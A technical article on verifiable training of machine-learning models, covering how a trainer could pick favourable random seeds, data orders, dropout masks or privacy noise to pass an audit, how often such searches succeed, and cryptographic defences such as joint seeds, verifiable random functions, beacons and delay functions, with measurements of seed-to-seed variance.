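To hide the order of the examples, VFT's private mode draws the minibatches inside the proof from a nonce, a random number used for one run only, and proves that each example belongs to the committed dataset. Proving membership alone would let the trainer pick any examples from that dataset, so the proof must also show that the trainer drew them using the nonce, and used the same nonce at every step. Before training, VFT publishes commitments to the dataset, the initial weights and a manifest that includes the seed policy. A verifier should also ask for a commitment to the nonce, since the trainer could otherwise switch nonces during the run.

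The private mode can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum number of examples per epoch from medical texts. Quotas limit how far a trainer can skew the mixture of examples, but they don't restrict the order of the examples.

An outsider can't repeat the sampling in private mode, so VFT can also alternate between the modes, for example by making every tenth epoch public so that outsiders can easily check it. But if the trainer knows in advance which epochs will be public, checking them gives no evidence about the others, because a trainer that wants to manipulate the order will do so in the private epochs.

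### A fair seed that only the trainer knows

A committed seed is still one the trainer picked. To make it fair without revealing it, both sides have to contribute:

1. The trainer draws a random number a and publishes a hiding commitment c_a to it, together with its commitments to the data and settings.
2. The verifier replies with a random number b, or both sides take b from a beacon.
3. The trainer computes s = a ⊕ b and trains with G(s).
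4. It proves that there exist D, a and W, matching c_D, c_a and c_W, such that W = Train(D; G(a ⊕ b)).

The trainer fixed a before it saw b, so it had no influence on s. The verifier knows b but not a, so to it every value of s is equally likely. The trainer never has to open its commitment, as it would at the end of Blum's coin flip, because the proof shows that it used the committed a. The trainer still learns s in step 3 and can abandon the run if it dislikes the result, so the regulator has to count registrations as before.

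A dishonest trainer could set a to zero or pass it on to someone. The seed would still be fair, because b is random, but it would no longer be secret. The verifier cannot tell from a hidden number whether the trainer drew it at random or kept it secret.

### Noise for differential privacy

For the initial weights and the shuffle, secrecy is usually optional. Differential privacy cannot do without it. A training method is differentially private with privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. The usual method computes the gradient g_i of each example separately, shortens it to a maximum length C, and adds noise to the sum:

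w ← w − (η/B) · ( Σ clip(g_i, C) + σC·z )

B is the size of the minibatch, σ sets the noise level, and z is a list of independent Gaussian numbers, one per weight.

If the seed for z is public, anyone who sees the weights before and after a step can subtract the noise, as with a predictable generator. Even with only the final model, an attacker who knows the noise and every record except one can train with and without the suspected record and see which result equals the published weights. Differential privacy is supposed to protect people against attackers who know all the other records.

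If the trainer picks the noise, the guarantee fails for a different reason. Noise usually makes a model less accurate, so the lender would like less of it. If the proof takes z as a free input, the lender can enter zeros. If z must come from a seed, the lender can't find a seed with much less noise, because over 10 million weights the total length of the noise typically varies by only about 0.02 percent between seeds. But it could try a thousand seeds and keep the most accurate model. That choice depends on the customers' records, whereas the calculation of ε assumes that the noise is independent of them, so the published model may reveal more than the certificate allows.

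The joint seed avoids both problems. The lender's customers have to trust the lender to keep its share secret, but they already trust it with the records.

The choice of minibatches also has to stay secret in many privacy calculations. If a step has privacy loss ε for the records in its minibatch, and each record enters the minibatch with probability q without anyone else knowing, the loss falls to

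ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With secret random minibatches of 64 out of 50,000 records and an ε of 1, the privacy loss is about 0.002 per step. Over the 781 steps of an epoch, the standard formula for combining losses gives about 0.3, with a δ of 10^−5. If the order is public and every record appears once per epoch, an observer knows which step used a given record, and the privacy loss for the epoch is 1. A lender that publishes its data order therefore can't use the 0.3 figure.

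Proofs of differentially private training exist, but they require a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues cite Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, as an example of certificates that can take on the order of 100 hours even for CIFAR-10. A newer system, VeriDP, handles models with up to 11.2 million weights and needs 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, according to Xia and colleagues' survey of reported computing requirements. One pass over 50,000 examples would therefore take about 5 hours to 5 days. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP's proof as showing that the trainer shortened each example's gradient and added the declared noise, but a regulator would still need to know who drew that noise.

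### Verifiable dropout

The joint protocol needs a new commitment for every seed. A verifiable random function avoids this by using one secret key for many seeds. The owner of the key can compute an output for any input, together with a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. Nobody else can predict the output, and each input has only one valid output. If the trainer registers its public key first and the verifier then supplies a fresh nonce as part of the input, the trainer can't choose the result.

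*Verifiable Dropout* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the random masks that switch off parts of a network. For each dropout layer at each step, the trainer hashes the model's name, the step, the minibatch, the layer and the verifier's nonce. It signs the hash with its secret key, then hashes the signature to get the seed. SHA-256 expands the seed into one 32-bit number per unit. With a dropout rate of 30 percent, the layer switches off every unit whose number is below 0.3 · 2^32. The trainer then runs this calculation in a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a proof that it executed a program correctly.

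In tests, verification correctly failed whenever Lee and colleagues replaced the seed, claimed a different dropout rate or altered the activations (the numbers passing through the layer). The proof accounted for most of the extra time, and making dropout deterministic added little. Proving one layer with at most a few thousand activations took on the order of ten seconds, and the time grew with the number of activations. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest proving only a random sample of layers and steps.

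Their construction has a gap that these tests would not reveal. They use Ed25519 signatures, which they acknowledge are not a standardized verifiable random function. An Ed25519 signature depends on a number that unmodified software computes from the key and the message, but verification doesn't check how the signer chose it. A trainer with modified software can produce many valid signatures for the same input, each with a different seed, so it can pick the mask it prefers. A standard verifiable random function would close the gap, as would a signature scheme like drand's, which allows only one valid signature per message.

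The verifier also learns the dropout mask. Lee and colleagues want to keep the mask private, but the trainer sends the seed along with the proof, and anyone with the seed can expand it into the mask. This is mostly harmless for dropout, since a random mask contains no information about the data. But if a trainer generated its privacy noise the same way, the verifier could subtract the noise. To keep the seed secret, the trainer would have to move the signature check into the proof and reveal only a commitment to the seed.

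The proof covers only the dropout operation on a rounded copy of the activations. It doesn't show that the activations came from the right weights or that later layers used the result, so it can only be one component of a proof of training.

### How published systems treat the seed

Few proof systems were designed with seed selection in mind. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the trainer and verifier agree in advance on the network and the training logic. Its examples of training logic include the number of steps, the optimization algorithm and the learning rates, but not a seed or a rule for choosing minibatches. For a network with 10 million weights and minibatches of 64, the system proves each step in less than a second, whereas the prover of Abbaszadeh and colleagues takes 15 minutes for a network of similar size. It is faster partly because it proves many steps and layers together.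 The trainer commits to the data and to the weights at every step, so a verifier could enforce a seed by requiring initial weights that match it and a permutation check on the minibatches.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues more explicitly require all minibatches and registered random components to follow from a master seed, with each component deriving its own random stream under a separate label. The labels keep the trainer from swapping the numbers for dropout with those for the shuffle. But the trainer picks the master seed when it writes its private specification, so the draw isn't fair. The conditions also don't specify how the initial weights follow from the seed. The trainer commits only to the weights' Merkle root, so it could choose them freely.

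The protocol could easily be changed to use a joint seed. The auditor already sends the trainer random numbers after the first commitment, to select the examples for a test step. It could send its share of the seed in the same message. The trainer would then have to compute and commit to the initial weights after this message instead of before it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also have the auditor check only a sample of the training steps. With 1,000 sampled steps, a trainer that corrupts 1 percent of the run has about a 0.004 percent chance of escaping detection. A trainer that replaces the minibatches in only 10 of a million steps escapes about 99 percent of the time. The audit therefore enforces the seed against large deviations from the prescribed order, such as sorting all the data, but usually misses a few well-chosen ones.

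| System | Who sets the randomness | How the verifier checks it | Does the verifier learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | The trainer, or the verifier if it wishes | Public initial weights and a permutation check | It knows the initial weights and the order |
| Sun and colleagues | Not among the listed settings | It would need an added check | Depends on the added check |
| VFT, public mode | A published seed | It recomputes the minibatches | Yes |
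| VFT, private mode | The trainer's nonce | The proof covers the sampling | No |
| Lee and colleagues | The trainer's key and the verifier's nonce | A signature and a proof of the mask | Yes |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The trainer, in a private specification | Proofs of sampled steps | No |

### Certifying the result instead of the path

A verifier can avoid the question of seeds by asking for a proof about the final model instead of the training run. For some simple models, every honest run should end near the same optimum, so it is enough to prove that the final model is near it. This property is called "optimum vicinity" in an approach presented at the CCS security conference in 2025.

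Logistic regression shows how it can work. Suppose the procedure adds a penalty of c·Σw_i² to the average error, which Garg and colleagues mention as common practice to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. The total L then has exactly one minimum w*, and for any weights w

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / 2c

The trainer therefore only has to prove that the gradient over the whole dataset is short. With c = 0.05 and a gradient of length at most 0.001, the weights lie within 0.01 of the optimum. An applicant's score w·x then differs from the optimal score by at most 0.01 times the length of x. For 1,024 features with values around 1, x has length about 32, so the scores differ by at most about 0.32. The lender could still pick a favourable model within this range, but the choice would affect only applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off. A stricter limit on the gradient narrows the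 range. The proof computes only one gradient over the data, however many steps or attempts the training took.

This approach doesn't carry over to deep networks, which have many minima. A small gradient shows only that the model is near one of them or at some other flat point. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoored network, whose gradient is zero everywhere, would pass a gradient test. The approach also can't certify differential privacy, because the noise has to keep the final weights from being an exact function of the data, and the optimum is such a function.

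Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, works for large language models because it proves only the committed model's results on the auditor's test sequences, not that the model is at an optimum. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable values before the trainer commits. The measure can be the average error on some text, the score on a safety test, or the difference in error between two groups of people. In benchmarks with sequences of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. If the time grows in proportion to the number of sequences, testing the largest model on 1,000 of them would take about 36 hours.

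But the verifier learns nothing about how the model was produced, so the lender can't use the proof to show that it left out forbidden records or added privacy noise. A stolen model passes as easily as one the lender trained itself. A lender that fails can also commit to a slightly different model and ask for a new test. The auditor can't reuse the old sequences, since the lender has seen them, and each new set gives a mediocre model another chance to do well by luck. To rule this out, the auditor has to count the lender's attempts, just as it would have to count registrations for a seed.

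## What is the most that repeated attempts can gain?

Counting a trainer's attempts helps only if the verifier knows how many it can tolerate. Cryptographers settle such questions with a security game, in which an attacker plays by fixed rules and one works out its best chance of winning. A game for training seeds could run as follows:

1. The verifier names the procedure, the datasets it would accept, and an unwanted property that a run might have.
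2. The trainer commits to one of these datasets and to all settings, then receives a fresh random seed.
3. It trains with the seed and inspects the result. It may return to step 2, with the same dataset or another one, until it has received q seeds.
4. It wins if any of its runs has the unwanted property, because it can prove that run and keep quiet about the rest.

In the lender's case, the unwanted property is passing the fairness test by luck. The number q counts every draw, whether it comes from another registration, a new blinding value or a harmless edit to the data.

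### A bound on the trainer's chances

For a dataset D, let p(D) be the share of seeds that give a run with the property, and let p be the largest p(D) among the datasets the verifier would accept. Each seed is fresh, so whatever the trainer learned from earlier attempts, the next one fails with probability at least 1 − p. All q attempts fail with probability at least (1 − p)^q, and therefore

Pr[the trainer wins] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^q ≤ qp

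The simpler expression qp is a good approximation when qp is small. With the lender's p of 1/200, ten attempts succeed with probability 4.9 percent, and qp gives 5 percent. At 200 attempts, qp gives 100 percent, but the true probability is 63 percent. At 1,000 attempts, the true probability is 99.3 percent. A regulator that wants to keep the chance of a lucky pass at or below 1 percent can allow the lender at most two attempts.

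The bound depends on how many seeds the trainer inspects, not on how many datasets it could have submitted. A trainer can choose from 2^50,000 harmless variants of CIFAR-10, but a variant counts toward the bound only after the trainer has computed and tested its seed.

The weak point is p, because it has to hold for every dataset the verifier would accept. Suppose the lender could leave out a few hundred records and get a file with which 1 seed in 20 passes. The lender would then need 14 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of 139. It can look for such a file in private by training on many candidates with seeds it makes up. Those runs do not count towards q, since it can never prove them, but it learns from them which file has the highest p(D). If some acceptable file gives the property with every seed, p is 1 and a fair seed offers no protection.

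Anyone can calculate p for a simple property of the data order, but someone has to measure it for a property of the trained model. If n fair runs show no instance of the property, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To allow ten attempts and keep the overall chance under 1 percent, the regulator must show that p is at most 1/1,000, which takes about 3,000 fair runs without a single instance. The result applies only to the dataset used in those runs.

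### The best of many runs

Often a trainer has no fixed score to reach and wants the highest one it can get. Keeping the best of several seeds is ordinary practice in language-processing research, and *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies this as a safe way to select a model. A trainer may therefore exceed q without meaning to deceive anyone.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed across seeds with standard deviation σ. The best of q runs then scores, on average, e_q · σ above the mean, where e_q is the expected maximum of q standard normal draws.

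| Runs | Lender's chance of a passing model | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.9 |

The last 9,000 runs add only about 0.6 standard deviations. e_q is at most √(2 ln q), or 3.0, 3.7 and 4.3 for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. This limit holds even if the runs are not independent, so a trainer cannot exceed it by using related datasets, as long as each run's score follows the same curve.

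If the lender's fairness score is normally distributed across seeds, a mark that 1 seed in 200 passes is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the mark were 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 1 seed in 32,000 would pass, and a lender who tried 200 seeds would have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding one that passed. A stricter mark is therefore a strong defence against searching for seeds. A lender with a fairer procedure could still meet it, because its scores would have a higher mean.

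How much a trainer gains in practice depends on the size of σ in real training and on whether seeds that do well on one test set also do well on other test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, once training was long enough, seeds that did well on one half of a test set had almost no advantage on the other half.

### Properties that show before training

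Some properties, such as which records the model sees last, follow from the seed alone, so a trainer can check them without training.

Suppose the lender wants three particular records to fall in the last 1 percent of the data order, where they are likely to leave the strongest trace in the model. A random order does this with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so the lender expects to try about a million seeds. If the procedure sorts the records by pseudorandom keys, the lender can reject 99 seeds out of 100 after computing the key of just one of the three records, without shuffling the whole file. The search then takes about two hashes per seed, and one of the graphics cards from the BADA55 experiment would finish it in about a hundredth of a second. With the 2^50 hashes that the BADA55 team computed in two days, the lender could place seven records instead of three.

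A quantum computer would shorten such a search further. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020) describes an attack whose probability of success grows with the square of the number of hashes, so on the order of a thousand hashes would be enough for the three records. An ordinary card can already do that search in a hundredth of a second, but the speed-up would matter for rarer properties.

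All of this assumes that the lender can compute seeds by itself. If it has to register before each beacon value, trying a million seeds takes a million registrations, which would be hard to overlook. When the trainer can compute seeds itself, the verifier needs two values of q, one for tests that require only a hash and a much smaller one for tests that require a training run.

A trainer can also use a test that takes little compute to choose which seeds get a full training run. If the lender knew that some feature of the starting weights raised the pass rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, it would search for seeds with that feature and need about 20 training runs instead of 200.

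Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, found a hint that such features exist. They trained the language model BERT on four text-classification tasks, using the same collection of sets of random initial values for its new 2,048-weight last layer on every task. One set gave the best average result on two tasks, the second best on another and the third best on the fourth. If this holds more widely, a trainer could test sets of initial weights on a small task and use only the best ones in larger runs. The evidence is limited to one model, four binary classification tasks and at most 25 sets of initial values per task.

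### Stopping weak runs early

A trainer can often tell before a run ends that it is not worth finishing. Dodge and colleagues trained BERT 2,100 times for three epochs each, changing only the seeds. On the three smaller datasets, the ranking of the runs partway through the first epoch already resembled the final ranking. On the largest dataset, the resemblance took two epochs to appear.

They then simulated a simple rule on these recorded runs. The trainer starts t runs, pauses them after a fraction f of the training, and continues only the m most promising. The price, in full runs, is

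t·f + m·(1 − f)

On a paraphrase-recognition task with a budget of 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41 runs, pause them after 30 percent of the training and continue 11. This uses 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20 full runs of compute and gives the trainer about twice as many draws. Dodge and colleagues report small but fairly consistent improvements from the rule. The normal model predicts small gains, because the expected best of 41 runs is only 0.3 standard deviations above the expected best of 20, even if the early ranking is perfect.

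Early stopping can save much more when the trainer is looking for a rare pass. Suppose that after a tenth of the training, the lender could discard nine runs out of ten and lose only a fifth of those that would have passed. For each passing model, it would start 250 runs on average and finish 25 of them, using as much compute as 47.5 full runs instead of 200. The percentages are assumptions, but they show how a verifier can underestimate q if it divides the trainer's computing budget by the compute needed for a full run. It would estimate q at 47 when the lender had inspected 250 seeds. A register of commitments avoids this problem because the lender has to register before it can start.

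A trainer can also get several draws from a single long run. In the same experiments, the best score a trainer could expect rose when it tested the model ten times per epoch instead of once at the end, because it could keep the best version. A trainer that may choose which checkpoint to prove can do the same even with a perfectly fair seed. If there are K checkpoints to choose from, and any given checkpoint has the unwanted property with probability p, the bound rises from qp to qKp. The commitment therefore has to fix the number of training steps.

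### Fresh seeds at every stage

Splitting a training run into stages, each with a new seed, can make the trainer's search for favorable randomness far more effective than it would be with a single seed. Suppose that, as a precaution, a designer makes each stage's seed a hash of the committed weights from the stage before, so that nobody knows the later random choices in advance. If the commitments are hiding, the trainer can change a blinding value at the end of any stage to get another seed for the next one, and repeat this until it likes the result. It then continues training from that result and keeps what it has gained.

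A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the final score is the sum of T independent contributions, one per stage, each with standard deviation σ/√T, so that the whole score has standard deviation σ. A trainer that makes k full runs and keeps the best gains e_k · σ. A trainer that tries k seeds at each stage and keeps the best each time gains

T · e_k · σ/√T = √T · e_k · σ

Both trainers compute k·T stages, which takes the same compute as k full runs, but the second gains √T times as much. With 16 stages and 10 tries, the first gains 1.5σ and the second gains 6.2σ. A trainer searching over full runs would need between two and three billion of them to find a score that high.

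This is an illustrative model and no one has measured the effect in training. It assumes that luck adds up evenly and that the trainer can recognize it at once. If the stages contribute unequally, with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_T, the factor √T becomes

(σ₁ + … + σ_T) / √(σ₁² + … + σ_T²)

Trying seeds stage by stage gains no more than searching over full runs if all the luck is in a single stage. If the last of 16 stages accounts for half of the variance and the others share the rest equally, it still gains 3.4 times as much. How accurately the trainer can judge each stage matters more. If the result it sees after a stage has correlation ρ with that stage's lasting contribution, its gain is multiplied by ρ. Later training may well undo some early luck, which would make ρ small. With 16 equal stages, trying seeds stage by stage is better than searching over full runs as long as ρ is above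 one quarter.

Even one retry per stage is dangerous. The better of two tries gains an average of 0.56 of a stage's standard deviation, so over 16 stages the trainer gains 2.3 standard deviations of a full run's result, using the compute of two runs. The trainer would have to search over about 50 full runs to gain as much. A rule that grants a new seed after every claimed crash could therefore do a lot of harm.

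Multi-round proofs made non-interactive with a hash have the same weakness. If a proof has four rounds and a cheating prover needs one particular 32-bit challenge in each, it succeeds against a live verifier with probability 2^−128. When the challenges come from a hash, the prover can try up to 2^30 hashes in each round and move on once it gets the challenge it needs. It passes each round with probability about 1/4, so it passes all four with probability about 1/256, using at most 2^32 hashes. With the same number of hashes against a single 128-bit challenge, it would succeed with probability 2^−96.

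Attema, Fehr and Klooß show in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* that with Q hashes and μ rounds, the chance of cheating can grow by a factor of about (Q/μ)^μ. They also prove that for a large class of commonly used proofs, it grows by a factor of at most Q + 1, however many rounds there are. Cheating in these proofs takes only one lucky challenge, in any round, so the prover has no luck to accumulate across rounds. In the four-round example, the prover needs luck in every round and can secure it one round at a time. A training score that adds up over many stages resembles the four-round example.

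Repeated attempts also help attackers in proof-of-stake blockchains, where a lottery weighted by stake decides who adds the next block. *Proof-of-Stake Longest Chain Protocols* (Bagaria, Dembo et al., 2019) studies a design in which every block supplies new randomness for the next lottery. A dishonest participant can freely enter the lottery after many different blocks, and can build a secret chain as fast as if its stake were e ≈ 2.7 times larger. The design is secure only if dishonest participants hold less than 1/(1 + e), or about 27 percent, of the stake. Using the same randomness for 10 blocks raises this limit to 39 percent, and the limit approaches 50 percent as the number of blocks grows.

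Longer intervals between new seeds make a blockchain more predictable, and participants who know early that they will win can sell their votes to a briber. In verified training, the trainer can safely know the whole data order in advance, provided it has already fixed the data and settings. The best interval is therefore the entire run, with one seed for everything.

A single seed does not work if data arrives during training, because the trainer could pick later data to suit an order it already knows. Each stage therefore needs its own beacon value, and the trainer must not be able to get a second one for the same stage. The trainer commits to the current weights and the new data, the register accepts one entry per stage, and the first beacon value after a set delay gives the seed. A trainer that rejects the result has to start again from the first stage, and the verifier counts this as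 a new attempt. The bound qp then applies again, but p has to allow for a trainer that picks each stage's data based on the run so far.

### How cryptographers budget for grinding

Designers of proof systems keep the chance of a lucky challenge tiny, and they measure how tiny in bits of security. Block and Tiwari, in *On the Concrete Security of Non-interactive FRI*, define a proof as having λ bits if

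Q / ε(Q) ≥ 2^λ for every Q

where ε(Q) is the success probability of a cheating prover that computes Q hashes. The probability is therefore at most Q/2^λ, which is the bound qp with a p of 2^−λ. A forum post, *STARK Round By Round Soundness and Security in Random Oracle Model*, gives the example of an attacker that does 2^86 units of work against a 96-bit proof and succeeds with probability at most 1/2^10.

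On this scale, there are 7.6 bits of protection against the lender's lucky pass and 20 against the three records falling at the end of the order. A cryptographer can add bits by using longer challenges or more checks, but a regulator can't, because p depends on the training procedure and the data, so the regulator has to limit q instead.

Cryptographers have also had problems with relying on an unproved p. FRI is a component of many fast proof systems, and designers often choose its settings on the assumption that the best known attacks are the best possible. Block and Tiwari examined deployed systems and found that, for all but one set of parameters, the provable security was 21 to 63 bits lower than designers assumed. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reports that researchers have since disproved some of the underlying conjectures, so a system advertised at 100 bits might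 have only 80. The Ethereum Foundation consequently asked the teams building proofs for its blockchain to reach 100 provable bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 by the end of the year. A regulator's estimate of p from a few thousand runs is much weaker evidence than either a proof or an assumption based on the best known attacks. The regulator should also check how many bits of security the proof system has, since a lender that can forge proofs has no need to search for a seed.

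Blockchain lotteries have to let ordinary participants win regularly, so their designers cannot make a bad draw that unlikely and instead limit the number of draws. Alpturer and colleagues note that on Ethereum, each further slot a manipulator controls at the end of an epoch doubles the manipulator's choices. The lender would therefore need to control the last eight slots to have more than 200 values to choose from. With 20 percent of the stake and no prior manipulation, the lender would get all eight in about 1 epoch out of 400,000, or about once in five years.

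If each output of a beacon helps to determine the next, an attacker may gain more attempts over many epochs. Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025) prove in *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* that this advantage is limited, because no single output can become much more likely than it should be. If grinding multiplies the probability of any seed by at most 2^g, it also multiplies the probability of any property of the seed by at most 2^g. This gives the bound qp again, with 2^g in place of q. They conclude that the beacon of Ouroboros Praos, the protocol behind the Cardano blockchain, is secure against attackers with up to about 12 percent of the stake, regardless of the attackers' computing power.

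Another approach is to make each draw take more computation. Starknet's *Technical Overview* describes a proof system in which the prover, after making its commitments, has to find a number whose hash begins with a required number of zeros. An honest prover does this once, while a cheating prover has to repeat it for every commitment it tries.

Cardano is considering a similar measure in its *Ouroboros Phalanx* proposal, which would add a verifiable delay function to its beacon. Honest participants would share 12 hours of computation in every five-day epoch, at about 10 minutes each, whereas an attacker would have to repeat the whole computation for every candidate. Cardano's *Ouroboros Randomness Manipulation* puts the computing cost of attacks on the beacon at 56 dollars to 3.1 billion dollars, depending partly on how thoroughly the attacker evaluates each candidate. Cardano estimates that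 the delay function would make an attack about 10^10 times more expensive, though specialized chips could compute the function five to ten times faster.

A trainer without access to a beacon could also pass the hash of its data through a delay function that takes an hour. The search for the three records would then take a million machine-hours instead of a hundredth of a second. The lender's search for a passing model would take 200 machine-hours on top of the training, but the delay would add only one hour if 200 machines ran in parallel.

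## How much do real training runs differ from seed to seed?

The gain from repeated attempts is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of scores across seeds. Measuring σ requires training the same model many times, changing only the seed. Researchers have done tens of thousands of such runs for small image classifiers, thousands for fine-tuned language models, and only a few for large models.

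### Thousands of image classifiers

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Each seed set all the random choices, and each run took 30 seconds on one graphics card. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent, with a σ of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent. In 500 longer runs, the average rose to 90.70 percent and σ was still 0.20 points, although accuracy had stopped improving well before the end. He also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with 50 seeds each. σ fell to about 0.1 points, but the seed affected only the last layer's initial weights and the minibatches.

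These results fit the normal model well. It predicts a best score of 90.91 for the 10,000 short runs and 91.31 for the 500 longer ones. Picard measured 90.83 and 91.41. For the ImageNet networks, the predictions are within 0.02 points of the measured values.

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Keller Jordan tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, up to 64 epochs. At 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best runs exceeded 95 percent. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

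### Why a lucky score fades on new data

A test set is a sample, so a run's score on it depends partly on how good the model is on images of this kind in general, and partly on which images in the set it happens to get right. Jordan found that in fully trained networks nearly all of the variation in score between runs comes from the second factor, because errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97 percent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 percent did.

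For problems with two classes, this leads to a simple formula. Suppose a share q of all runs labels an image "cat". Jordan uses an earlier finding that about a share q of such images really are cats. A random run is then wrong about such an image with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its answer is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over n independent test examples, with e for the average error rate, this gives

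σ² ≈ e / 2n

The formula predicted the spread very accurately on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. It requires no repeated training, so a verifier can use it to estimate how much luck can affect the score on a test of a given size.

Jordan also derived a way to estimate the real part of the spread, which is the σ one would measure with unlimited test examples. If both parts are roughly normal, the average share of a selected gain that carries over to new data is the real variance divided by the variance on the test set. The last column applies this rule to his measurements.

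| Training | Runs | σ on the test set | Real σ | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 network, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base, recognizing paraphrases | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, recognizing paraphrases | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Seeds make a real difference when training is too short or unstable. BERT-large is unstable on small datasets, where some runs fail altogether and end up close to always guessing the more common answer, so picking a good seed at least avoids a failure. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) suggests that fast training alone does not make seeds matter much. It repeated a much faster training procedure 10,000 times per setting, and in every setting the real variance was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

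Researchers disagree about whether to tune the seed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Steven Bethard argues that they should tune it like any other setting, such as the learning rate. That is sound advice for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it mostly fits the seed to the validation set, since the 15 percent of seeds that do best on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

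When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear model with a penalty on large weights, σ was below 0.01 points. If a lender uses logistic regression with such a penalty and trains it to the optimum, it therefore has almost nothing to gain from trying different seeds.

### Initial weights or data order?

Some proof systems enforce the data order but not the initial weights, so it matters how much of the spread each causes. In their 2,100 runs of BERT-large, Dodge and colleagues combined every seed for the new last layer with every seed for the data order. They used 25 of each on three small tasks and 15 of each on a larger set of film reviews. The table gives σ in hundredths of each task's score.

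| Task | Both seeds vary | Only the data order varies | Only the initial weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Entailment between sentences | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Grammatical correctness | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Film reviews | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Fixing only the initialization seed or only the data-order seed leaves more than 85 percent of the spread between runs. A system such as ZKAudit, which sets only the data order, would therefore have barely limited a trainer in this experiment.

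Other studies disagree about whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. Of those Jordan reviews, two found a larger effect from the initial weights and one from the data order. A fourth, by Summers and Dinneen, found that changing a single bit of the initial weights produces as much variation as changing every source of randomness. Jordan replicated this, although the result depended on the length of training. So a tiny change to the learning rate may well give a trainer as good a chance of a lucky run as a new seed would.

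Dodge and colleagues tested whether some seeds do well whatever they are combined with. They compared the best and worst seed of each type on each task, and all eight differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. This overstates the significance, because they picked the extremes before comparing them. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ with a p-value of about 0.005. Five of the eight p-values are around that size or larger. Only two are far smaller, those for initial weights on paraphrases (0.000002) and for data order on film reviews (0.000013). Some seeds may therefore do well in any combination, but the evidence is weaker than eight significant results suggest.

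### Language models trained from scratch

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models from scratch with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the minibatches. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly stable. Only two of the fifty runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, both of them at 410 million weights and both much worse than the rest. In both, the training error suddenly jumped.

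These outliers are failed runs, so they do little to help a trainer looking for a high score. They matter more when a trainer claims a run failed and asks for a new seed, because at this size the claim is believable.

The same experiment also casts doubt on stopping weak runs early. The final ranking of BERT runs was often clear within the first epoch, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy from statistics of the weights. A trainer might still find a better early signal, since the two failing runs began to behave oddly long before their scores dropped.

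Studies of larger models include far fewer repeated runs. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing only the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had enough compute to run three seeds for one of its configurations at 3 billion weights, and ran the others once each. Its main conclusion held with all three seeds. A smaller effect, on how well the model retrieves text word for word, appeared with two seeds and reversed with the third, so a trainer free to choose the seed could have reported either result.

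### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds. Test scores varied more between seeds than with any tested change to the data or method. But with every seed, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A trainer could have searched for a seed that gave a higher score, but probably would not have found one that made the model reason in another language.

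In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the attempts that the model learns from. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find elements on a computer screen, started three runs from identical weights. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts each run used, the order of those prompts, and the random sampling of the model's attempts. A trainer who picks the seed therefore has some control over the data as well.

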